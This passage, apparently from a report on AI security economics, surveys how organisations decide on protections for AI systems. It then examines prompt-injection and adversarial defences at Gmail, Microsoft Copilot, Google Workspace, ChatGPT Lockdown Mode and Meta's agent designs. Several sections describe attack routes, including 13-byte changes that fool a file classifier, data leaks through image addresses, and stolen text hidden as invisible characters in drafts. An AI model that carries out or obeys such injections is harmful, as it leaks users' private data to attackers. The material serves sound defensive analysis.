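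These estimates assume that the assistant reads pages at random and that nobody is targeting it. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular websites, so an assistant that mostly visits those should encounter fewer injections. One that reads job applications may encounter more, because applicants have something to gain. The researchers found 48 injections on 23 websites that promoted a job candidate.

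A company's own logs are a better source on attacks aimed at it. Microsoft recommends searching email, chat messages and click records for URLs that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match in email shows only that the link arrived, and a match in the click records shows that someone opened it. To learn whether the attack worked, the company has to check what the assistant has saved in its memory.

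Logs also have to go back far enough to catch attackers who prepare for months. Microsoft's sample searches cover a week, and its tool keeps up to 30 days of raw data, so these attackers could finish their early attempts long before anyone searched for them. The company should keep the full text of blocked messages for more than 30 days, because a series of small changes after each block is the clearest sign of an adaptive attacker.

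The number of attempts is a less reliable sign. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a six-week contest in 2021 in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams got perfect scores. The winners sent 320 queries, fewer than eight a day, while the fourth-placed team sent 9,982. An alarm triggered by heavy traffic would catch the fourth-placed team but probably miss the winners.

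Finding no tailored attacks in the logs is reassuring only if the company would have noticed such attacks. If staff notice each attack with probability *q*, the chance that they miss all *n* attacks is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The table shows the number of attacks for which this chance is about 5%.

| Chance of noticing each attack | Attacks that could all go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

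The company can estimate *q* by having someone send the assistant 50 tailored injections without warning the staff who monitor it. If the staff notice five, *q* is about 10%, and a year with no known attacks is consistent with more than two attacks a month. That risk may be acceptable to the wholesaler, whose mailbox holds little worth stealing. The law firm could lose a merger document to any one of those attacks, so an empty log doesn't justify stopping at baseline protection.

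## What surveys and interviews show about how organisations decide

The wholesaler and the law firm considered their likely attackers and chose a level of protection. Surveys suggest that many real organisations never make that choice. Researchers have mostly asked whether an organisation has any security practices for AI, not whether those practices would stop an adaptive attacker, so a "yes" can mean anything from a written policy to months of testing.

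### How many organisations protect their AI systems

For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid the research company Ipsos to question a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities in late 2025. The survey found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans. About 7% of all UK businesses therefore had security practices for AI.

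The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In its survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Some 40% of all organisations surveyed repeated the assessment periodically, and 24% did it once.

Much of the difference is probably due to who answered. The Forum's 804 respondents were senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. More than half of the businesses in the UK survey had fewer than ten employees. Assessing a tool is also easier than protecting it, since a company could assess its email assistant by reading the vendor's security policy.

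DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) drew on 350 telephone interviews with businesses in early 2024. Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for it, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. The later figure of 24% is not directly comparable with the 40%, because it includes businesses that were only considering AI and because the 2024 sample was unusually careful about security. A third of that sample had commissioned or run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, compared with 11% in DSIT's broader survey the year before. Only 3% of the businesses called took part, and DSIT deliberately included extra medium and large ones.

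Of the 150 respondents who said they had or intended to have such practices, 29% did not know what the practices were, although they had said they were the right person to ask. The practice named most often, by 27%, was "firewalls for AI", which could mean a filter on prompts or an ordinary network firewall.

### Who makes the decision

In the smallest UK businesses, the person most responsible for cyber security is usually someone whose main job is something else. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 22% of the people who answered for these businesses were chief executives, 16% were owners and only 3% were in IT roles. In large businesses, 26% were IT directors. DSIT also found that 48% of all businesses used an outside security provider.

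Organisations that red-team their own AI systems (test them by attacking them) divide the work among several kinds of staff. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including in-house testers, contractors, engineers and product managers. It covers only work on harm to users, so it is a better guide to how organisations test for harmful output than to how they protect company data.

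Most businesses buy AI ready-made, and many seem to leave its security to the vendor without asking what the vendor does. In the 2024 survey, DSIT found AI-specific security practices at 31% of businesses that had bought off-the-shelf products and 63% of those that had paid someone to develop a system for them, though the second group included only 35 businesses. When interviewers asked all 350 businesses which security features they expected AI companies to build in, 39% said none in particular, 33% were unsure and only 2% mentioned protection against hacking.

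Relying on the vendor can be sensible, since the vendor can spread the cost over many customers. But the vendor has little commercial reason to pay for adaptive robustness if customers neither ask for it nor compare products on it.

The share of large UK businesses that require suppliers to hold some security certification rose from 21% to 41% in a year. About a quarter require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers firewalls, secure settings, access controls, malware protection and software updates. A supplier could meet all five requirements and still sell an assistant with no defence against prompt injection.

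### How many practitioners have met attacks

The most detailed answer comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 139 practitioners, mainly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said someone had got round their AI systems.

Only five participants (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Two of these cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that the errors were deliberate. In another, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job. Most of the other descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned ordinary security problems, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

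One participant described an adaptive attack without counting it as one. Users had tried different comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned so others could get past the filters. The participant mentioned this only in reply to a later question about a different kind of attack. If others made similar omissions, the 3.6% figure is too low.

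Smaller studies give less precise evidence. Grosse and colleagues report that Bieringer and colleagues found evidence of rudimentary attacks in 15 interviews. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%, and these respondents were volunteers, recruited partly at a cybersecurity conference. Finding a vulnerability also does not mean that anyone had exploited it.

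Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues approached declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject, had not encountered it or thought it irrelevant to their field. The people who did take part were therefore probably better informed than practitioners in general.

### Reasons for doing little

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 11 industries. Raff and colleagues report that only six of them were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Grosse and colleagues later asked practitioners to explain in their own words why they thought particular attacks were irrelevant. The table shows how many replies gave each reason.

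| Reason | Poisoning (51 replies) | Evasion (49 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot reach the data | 14 | 11 |
| Irrelevant to how the organisation uses AI | 9 | 10 |
| No one would be motivated to attack | 8 | 7 |
| A defence is already in place | 5 | 4 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 |

A further five replies on poisoning said that people checked the data.

These judgements are mostly about exposure to attack, and they may have been right. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the attacks that researchers study with how companies use AI. It suggests that practitioners worry little because outsiders get little access to their models. A hospital that trains a model on its own clinical records and uses it internally has less to fear than a company whose model accepts input from anyone.

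The argument from access is much weaker for assistants built on language models, because an outsider needs only an employee's email address to get text to the email assistant. A company that applies its 2022 reasoning to such an assistant would therefore underestimate its exposure, even if that reasoning was sound for its older models.

Other practitioners did little about security because they lacked knowledge of it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. Kakkad and colleagues report that Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a lack of exposure to the subject and its tools was a major obstacle to awareness.

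Businesses gave DSIT similar reasons in 2024. Among those with no AI-specific practices and no intention of introducing any, 14% had not considered the matter or knew too little, and 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive. Another 11% thought AI was not used widely enough to justify special measures, and 10% said their general security covered it. A business that has never considered the question may happen to have the same level of protection as one that has deliberately, and possibly wisely, kept sensitive material away from its AI.

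Past experience gives most businesses little reason to spend more. Among UK businesses that had noticed a breach or attack of any kind in the previous year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about 5% put it at £4,000 or more. DSIT warns that a survey of this size cannot reliably measure rare, very expensive incidents. Those are the incidents that would justify adaptive robustness.

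### Reasons for doing more

Organisations in the 2022 survey had more safeguards if they had already experienced an attack, thought one likely or had been using machine learning for longer. Their size made no significant difference. The link with past attacks could mean organisations wait for an incident before they act, but those with better monitoring may also notice more incidents. The safeguards included documentation and incident response plans, so having more of them does not mean a model is harder to fool.

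Grosse and colleagues found that people who know more about machine-learning security worry more about attacks, and Kakkad and colleagues found the same for people with a background in cybersecurity. It is hard to tell whether training caused this concern or people sought training because they were already concerned. Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which training data deletes the model. Some participants were highly concerned about it, though its average rating was well below those of the real attacks. Ratings of concern therefore reflect some general anxiety as well as knowledge of particular threats.

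Customers and insurers can strongly influence which security measures an organisation adopts. In interviews for the 2025 survey, a small technology business said it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it. Regulation came up mainly as a reason for delay, because some organisations were waiting for clearer rules before using AI at all.

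The main worry about stronger protection is its effect on accuracy and convenience. About two-thirds of the professionals Kakkad and colleagues surveyed thought that security practices would mainly affect a model's accuracy. Among non-technical factors, they rated money below ethics and convenience, though people who do not control a budget may find it easy to rank money last.

An interviewee from a medium-sized transport or storage business said it had deliberately chosen its level of security. The business wanted to do "the basic things necessary to be a hard target" but feared that going further would make it less competitive and its staff's work harder. That is a reasonable case for baseline protection, although the interviewee was talking about security in general rather than AI.

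Organisations sometimes buy products that do not meet their stated requirements. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told interviewers about a software project in which it had pointed out that the new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, a basic login protection, but had adopted the database anyway. An organisation that compromises on something so easy to check will probably not insist on robustness, which is much harder to verify.

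### When expert opinion and recorded incidents disagree

Practitioners' concerns have changed with the technology. Poisoning was the largest concern in the 2020 interviews. In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, the largest share of respondents (34%, up from 22% a year earlier) named data leaks as their main concern about generative AI, while 29% named attackers' growing capabilities, down from 47%.

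In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, published a ranking of risks to language-model applications, with prompt injection first. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

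OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true of mature security teams, but it is hard to reconcile with the UK finding that only a quarter of businesses using or considering AI have any security practices for it. Practitioners may also overrate injection because they hear about it constantly. The incident count cannot show which explanation is right, because strong defences, unnoticed attacks and a lack of attackers would all keep it low.

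The evidence is less divided on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. This risk rose from sixth place to third on the list. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity supports the list and works in this field, so it has an interest in the result.

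### What respondents weigh and what they leave out

The same considerations recur across these studies: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether it handles anything sensitive, whether anyone would bother to attack it, what customers and insurers require, and whether protection would make the system less useful. Several correspond informally to terms in Raff and colleagues' proposed cost model. Respondents who doubt that attackers are interested are estimating the share of inputs that are attacks, and those who say their data are not sensitive are estimating what an attack would cost. But respondents rarely gave numbers, so it is hard to tell whether a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting.

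Respondents say much less about the attacker's effort. In the table for each attack, only three replies mention that it would be hard to carry out. The number of attempts an attacker can make and what the attacker learns from each one are not among the common reasons, although both make a large difference in laboratory tests. Trade-offs between goals such as catching attacks and avoiding false alarms came up only four times when Grosse and colleagues asked about practitioners' most pressing security challenges. Short written answers may leave out things that people consider at work, so this is only weak evidence that organisations ignore these factors.

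One large transport or storage business told DSIT that it had decided against cyber insurance and was spending on faster recovery instead. Its choice resembles the economic result that repair can be a better investment than prevention when attacks are cheap.

A company that wants to choose deliberately could start by checking each reason its staff give. If they say the email assistant handles nothing sensitive, someone can look for contracts, passwords and personal data in the mailboxes it can open. If they say outsiders cannot reach it, someone can email it from a private account.

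## Case reports on email scanning and AI assistants

Surveys rarely record how an organisation weighed one protection against another. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have explained more of their reasoning about products that read files and messages from strangers. These are the companies' own accounts, so they tend to cover problems the company has already dealt with. Only one, a study of Gmail, gives enough measurements for outsiders to judge how well the chosen defence works.

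### A weak component in Gmail's malware scanner

Gmail checks attachments in stages. A quick scan looks for signatures of known malware. Other software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

Magika, a neural network that Google has released to the public, identifies file types. Its developers never presented it as robust, and invited people to look for inputs that fool it. Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types. Google reported that the change sent 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. Magika therefore improved protection against ordinary malware, which was not designed to fool it.

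Magika also gave adaptive attackers a new way to evade detection. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, showed that an attacker could bypass the PDF scanner by making Magika mistake a PDF for another file type, which sent the file to the wrong scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Changing 13 bytes, without affecting how the file worked, fooled it in 90% of cases.

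The attack was easy to compute because anyone could download the public version, which had the same parameters as the one in Gmail.

The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, had Gmail's permission to try the attack on the live service. They got a malicious PDF through to another of their own accounts, but only after removing ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Some recipients would not open a file without a familiar ending, so the 90% figure understates how hard the real attack was.

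### Choosing a defence for the file router

Google could not take back the public model, but it could run a different, private one. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues compared several ways to do this. They assumed that attackers would know the method, train their own substitute models and hope that whatever fooled the substitutes would also fool Gmail.

| Change to the private model | Attackers' success | Cost or weakness |
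|---|---|---|
| Retrain it with a different random seed | 35% with 10 bytes changed | Success rises towards that of a white-box attack as attackers train more substitutes |
| Read bytes from secret positions in the file | Over 90% for attackers who train enough substitutes | Attackers can narrow down the positions by sending test files |
| Train it on files with up to 10 altered bytes | Near 100% once attackers change more bytes than that | Accuracy falls from 99% to 97% |
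| Train it on files with up to 15 altered bytes | Near 100% once attackers change more bytes than that | Accuracy falls below 90% |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 20% with 50 bytes changed | Fails if the key leaks |

Adversarial training, the method in the third and fourth rows, triples the errors when it lowers accuracy by two percentage points to 97%, adding 20,000 misidentified files in every million. If one attachment in 100,000 is an attack on Magika, the break-even condition of Raff and colleagues implies that this loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs about 2,060 times as much as an ordinary error. At 90% accuracy, the ratio is 10,000. Both ratios are too low, because they assume that adversarial training stops nearly all attacks, and an attacker can defeat it by changing a few more bytes.

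Google chose the secret key, a method that borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Gmail applies a single round to each file before passing it to the private model, which learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Attackers without the key cannot work out how a change to the file will alter the model's input. More rounds would hide the file better but destroy the patterns the model needs, and accuracy drops sharply. One round reduces accuracy only slightly and adds less than a microsecond per file. The attackers in this test had trained 512 substitute models with different keys.

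### When a component is robust enough

The researchers wanted to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, rather than to make it impossible to fool. This is a lower standard than adaptive robustness, but a practical one. Suppose that fooling Magika takes an hour and getting past the PDF scanner takes ten days. Increasing the time needed to fool Magika to eleven days would help a great deal, but increasing it to 100 days would add nothing more, because the attacker would go through the PDF scanner instead.

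A defender can use this rule to decide when to stop strengthening one component, but only if they know how hard the others are to beat. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues give no comparable figure for the specialised scanners, so their results do not show that Magika is no longer the weakest part.

The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Most common binary formats leave room for over 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file, so an attacker who needs 50 has plenty of space. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that someone who obtains the key or the private model could still succeed.

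An attacker can also test files on Gmail itself instead of using substitutes. Anyone can open an account, send it altered files and see which ones arrive. The 20% figure does not cover this kind of search, which the researchers say could defeat the defence with enough attempts. Gmail's defence therefore removes the advantage of having the public model, but other measures, such as limits on suspicious accounts, are needed to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

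### Microsoft Copilot and injections that succeed

Microsoft's Copilot assistants read emails, documents and web pages that outsiders may have written. In July 2025, Microsoft explained that it tries to build these products so that a prompt injection can succeed without harming the customer, rather than relying on blocking every injection.

Microsoft's first defences are probabilistic. One is Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between all the words, or convert the whole text into a code that the model can read. Another is Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft trains on known injections in several languages and keeps updating. In laboratory tests, Spotlighting gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost no extra protection against adaptive attacks, so Microsoft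 has good reason to add further defences.

The deterministic defences limit what an injection can achieve. Copilot can normally read whatever its user can read, but a company can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. An injection cannot lift that restriction, even if Copilot follows its instructions. The user cannot get a summary of those files either. The defence also depends on correct labelling, so it does not protect a contract that nobody has labelled.

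Microsoft also blocks particular ways for data to leave. For example, an injection can make the assistant find a confidential number and display an image whose web address contains it. The user's browser then sends the number to the attacker's server when it fetches the image, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft closed this route after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, and later blocked related ones, such as certain untrusted links. An attacker can get around such a block by finding another route, but not by rewording the injection. An attacker who can see the effect of a tool being used might even leak data one bit at a time, by making the assistant either use the tool or not.

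Microsoft asks for the user's consent where neither detection nor blocking is enough. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This is slower than letting the assistant reply alone, and its value depends on how carefully users read the drafts. Suppose an employee approves 40 drafts a day and an attacker has tampered with one in 10,000. The employee will see about one tampered draft per working year, among thousands of good ones.

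Microsoft's advice to other organisations, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists further drawbacks of using several layers of defence: delays, false alarms, more complicated systems and ongoing maintenance. It gives no figures for these or for how many attacks each layer stops.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, reasoning that any text a model reads is supposed to influence the output. Microsoft rates an injection as "critical" if it can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions without that user's involvement, and as "important" if the victim has to click something. The same ratings apply to altered images and other inputs that fool a classifier, so severity depends on the harm rather than the technique.

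Microsoft also does not count extracting a product's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

Rating injections by impact lets a company focus on those that can do the most damage. But an injection that only makes a summary omit a deadline would get neither rating, and could still seriously harm the user. A company that makes decisions from an assistant's summaries may therefore need a broader definition than its vendor's.

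### Testing and updating Google Workspace

Google faces much the same problem with Gemini in Workspace, its suite of email and office software. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated test for it. A simulated user mentions a secret, such as a passport number, to an email agent and later in the conversation asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker has written. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the secret to the attacker.

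Google's attack programs refine each email over many attempts. One starts with a plain request for the secret and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that make success more likely. Two of the three methods use a probability score from the target, which a real outsider would not have, while the third uses only the target's replies. An email must also work on many different conversations that the attacker has never seen, so Google is testing for attacks that are both adaptive and scalable.

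The resulting attack success rate measures only part of the risk, although the title of Google's account suggests it measures the whole. It also covers only one kind of harm, and a defence that stops attackers from stealing passport numbers may do nothing to stop them from deleting calendar entries.

The software developer Simon Willison objected that this kind of testing seemed to aim at a better filter, and that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" because one successful theft is enough. His criticism is fair for a persistent attacker but too harsh for copied attacks. Google says it expects no single defence to solve the problem and wants to combine testing with monitoring and ordinary security engineering.

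Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes that combination. Classifiers remove suspicious content, and extra instructions tell the model to keep to the user's task. Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which closes the same route that Microsoft closed, and it removes suspicious links from its answers. It may also ask for confirmation before a risky action such as deleting a calendar event. Google's stated aim is to make attacks more difficult, so that attackers have to spend more or use methods that are easier to spot. Google does not report how expensive attacks have become.

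The layers need constant updating. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers paid for their reports, and public sources. Google reproduces each attack, catalogues it and generates variants for training and testing. For an urgent threat, staff can change a rule or block a piece of text without waiting to retrain a model, which matters most against a newly shared template.

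Google then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with the new defence switched on and off. Comparing the two shows how much protection the defence adds, which a single block rate cannot show. Google keeps the test attacks separate from the training attacks, but both come from the same catalogue. A defence could do well on the test by learning to recognise variants of known tricks, as happened with the training collections that He and colleagues studied. The results are therefore better evidence of baseline protection than of protection against new kinds of attack. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adapted to the defences of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases.

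### An optional stricter mode in ChatGPT

Microsoft and Google have to choose defaults that suit nearly everyone, but OpenAI has added a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for the few customers who need more protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It is intended for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, whom Herley would expect targeted attackers to choose. OpenAI says the mode is "not necessary for most users".

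OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is meant to stop stolen data from leaving. An ordinary web request, like an image request, can carry a secret in its address, so the mode cuts off most live connections. The table lists the main functions that users lose, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Function | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be missing or out of date |
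| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them, though it can still generate images |
| Deep research, which searches the web at length | Off |
| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, but users can upload files themselves |
| Connections to other apps | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators decide for large organisations |

These restrictions are deterministic, but they do not prevent every attack. An injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and data can leak through an app that an administrator has allowed. OpenAI warns against letting the assistant write to any app, even a trusted one, if an attacker might be able to see the result. An attacker might, for example, read a comment on a document that the company shares with outsiders. The mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding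 assistant, so a company that locks down ChatGPT may still be exposed through Codex.

An optional mode helps only if the right people use it. Users of personal accounts have to recognise that they are likely targets, and can switch the mode off whenever it makes a chat inconvenient. In a large organisation, an administrator can assign it to chosen staff. The law firm should choose them by access to data rather than rank. Its senior partners are obvious targets because their names are on its website, but a junior lawyer who can open the same merger documents is equally useful to an attacker.

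For everyone else, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that connect its products to the internet, and lets users decide whether to use them. It plans to remove each label once it thinks the safeguards are good enough. A label doesn't make the product less convenient, but it is the weakest of these measures because it protects only people who read it and then decide against the feature.

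### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that builds its own agent can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous in combination: the agent processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Meta says an agent should have at most two of these in any session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections. If a task needs all three, the agent should run under supervision, either by a person or through another reliable check.

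A stranger can write to the email assistant, and the assistant can search the mailbox and send what it finds. Removing any one of these three properties prevents a stranger from using the assistant to steal email, but each removal has a different drawback.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads email only from trusted senders | Handling enquiries from new customers |
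| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real mailbox | Most of the work that staff want it for |
| External actions | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each message | Answering strangers on its own |

The plumbing wholesaler would probably choose the last option, because it needs to read enquiries from strangers but can have someone check the replies. A coding agent inside a company might reasonably give up untrusted input instead. Meta describes one that reads only material by known authors so it can work quickly without constant approval.

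The rule is easy to apply at the design stage and needs no estimate of how clever the attacker is. But it is less precise than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as trusted, and a colleague's email may contain a paragraph forwarded from a stranger. Meta also warns that users may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule does not address less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer.

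Testing agents separately can also miss attacks that pass from one to another. Suppose one agent summarises suppliers' emails, and another uses the summaries and the company's bank details to make payments. Each may pass the test on its own, yet an injection in a supplier's email can reach the second agent through the first. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes a check for the whole team, which maps every path that text can take between agents. The team fails if untrusted text and private data can both reach any agent able to change something. In the paper's repaired example, models read only a few fixed fields from what an outside sender wrote. That would be enough for an invoice number and an amount, but the agents could not consider a supplier's explanation of why the amount had changed.

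### Designs that limit what an injection can do

Designers can use the Rule of Two to see which combinations to avoid, but it does not cover how to build an agent that is still useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do so. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Microsoft took part in this work and presents the patterns as deterministic protection for specific situations.

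| Pattern | How it works | Function lost | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that the list does not cover | Nothing, if it is in the data that the actions return |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside text | Changing course after reading | Alter the details of an action, such as the body of an email |
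| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split up by document | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Letting the main model react to the text | Tamper with whatever the second model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that handles the outside text | Steps that the program did not foresee | Alter the content that the program passes on |
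| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that reflect the user's wording | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because its sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger has written. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant can decide to read the calendar and write one email before it opens the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a third action, though it can change the content of the email.

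Replies to strangers are more dangerous. In one sample request, the user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, using the user's recent messages. The assistant's plan has to include a search and a reply, which are all an attacker needs. A hidden instruction could widen the search and put the stolen text into the reply as invisible characters, so the user could read the draft carefully and still approve it. A company that relies on user approval should therefore also strip invisible characters from outgoing messages.

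Researchers disagree about how practical these designs are. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL, a worked-out version of code-then-execute, stops nearly all injections in the AgentDojo office tasks and completes about as much ordinary work as an undefended agent. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action, so it can refuse to send a file to an address an attacker supplied. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that such designs often make agents much less useful and need a lot of work for each new task.

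The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. An office assistant can often plan ahead, whereas an agent that fixes software has to run the code, see what fails and revise its plan. Hu and colleagues propose having one agent read the untrusted material and send short hints to another, which has the power to act. Longer hints make the second agent more useful but leave more room for an injection, so the designer can set the hint length to balance usefulness against security. The defence looks deterministic but is probabilistic, because it depends on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models need long injections. If attackers find short ones that work, the same limit on hints will protect less.

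### Why the companies chose different protections

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends stronger controls as the possible harm increases, and suggests considering the worst result an agent can cause before another person or system has to make a separate decision. At worst, an assistant that sends email freely might send a stolen contract to an attacker, while one that only writes drafts might produce a misleading draft, unless the data can get out some other way.

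Four considerations explain much of what the companies chose in these cases. The companies do not describe their decisions in exactly these terms, so some entries in the table are inferences from what they built.

| | Gmail's file router | Copilot and Gemini in Workspace | ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value at risk** | Any recipient's computer | Whatever the user can read | Sensitive data of likely targets |
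| **Attacker's access** | Can test files on their own account; also had the model itself until Google replaced it | Can send an email or share a document, and can practise on their own account | The same, with more reason to persist |
| **Tolerance for false positives** | Very low | Low for blocked content, higher for requests to confirm | High, since users accept the loss of whole functions |
| **Reversibility of harm** | Poor once the recipient opens the file | Poor for leaked data, good for unsent drafts | Poor for leaked data |

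Gmail and Lockdown Mode differ most in their tolerance for false positives. A mistake by Gmail's router affects people who never chose extra security and may not know that the router exists. Google therefore rejected adversarial training when it reduced accuracy by two percentage points, and chose a defence that users would not notice. People who turn on Lockdown Mode have agreed to lose live browsing altogether, which would be an unreasonable default.

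Microsoft and Google ask users to confirm actions such as sending an email or deleting an event because these are harder to reverse. Summaries don't need approval, since the user can ask for another. Limiting confirmation to actions that are hard to reverse also keeps requests infrequent, so users are more likely to read them.

Microsoft and Google use similar protections, but this is only weak evidence that these are sensible choices for a mass-market assistant, because both companies follow the same research and have the same commercial reason to keep their assistants convenient. Neither has published how often attacks succeeded before and after it added each layer, and OpenAI gives no such figures for Lockdown Mode.

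A company that buys one of these assistants can still decide how to handle individual actions. The wholesaler could let its assistant confirm existing customers' orders without approval, since a wrong confirmation takes one phone call to correct. At the law firm, a person should approve every external message, and the assistant should have no access to merger documents while answering a stranger.

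## How AI developers set safeguards against dangerous misuse

A developer whose model could help people make a biological weapon or break into a power company has to worry about its own users, whereas attacks on a company's email assistant usually come from outsiders. Users see every reply, can reword a refused request at once, and can often open a new account after losing the old one. OpenAI lets users choose whether to turn on Lockdown Mode, but the developer cannot leave the choice of protection to the likely victims of these misuses, who may never have used the product.

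Herley's economic argument is also less reassuring for dangerous misuse, because a person planning mass murder does not need a profit, and one success could do more harm than a million ordinary jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are easy to copy, so if an expert spends seven hours finding one and 100 people use it, the effort averages about four minutes per person.

Safeguards should ideally withstand attackers who adapt to them (adaptive robustness), but no developer has fully achieved this. Developers instead reserve their strongest safeguards for a few kinds of misuse, where they try to make jailbreaks hard to find and to block them quickly once they are found.

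### The attackers Anthropic planned for in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. They were meant to stop individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wanted significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

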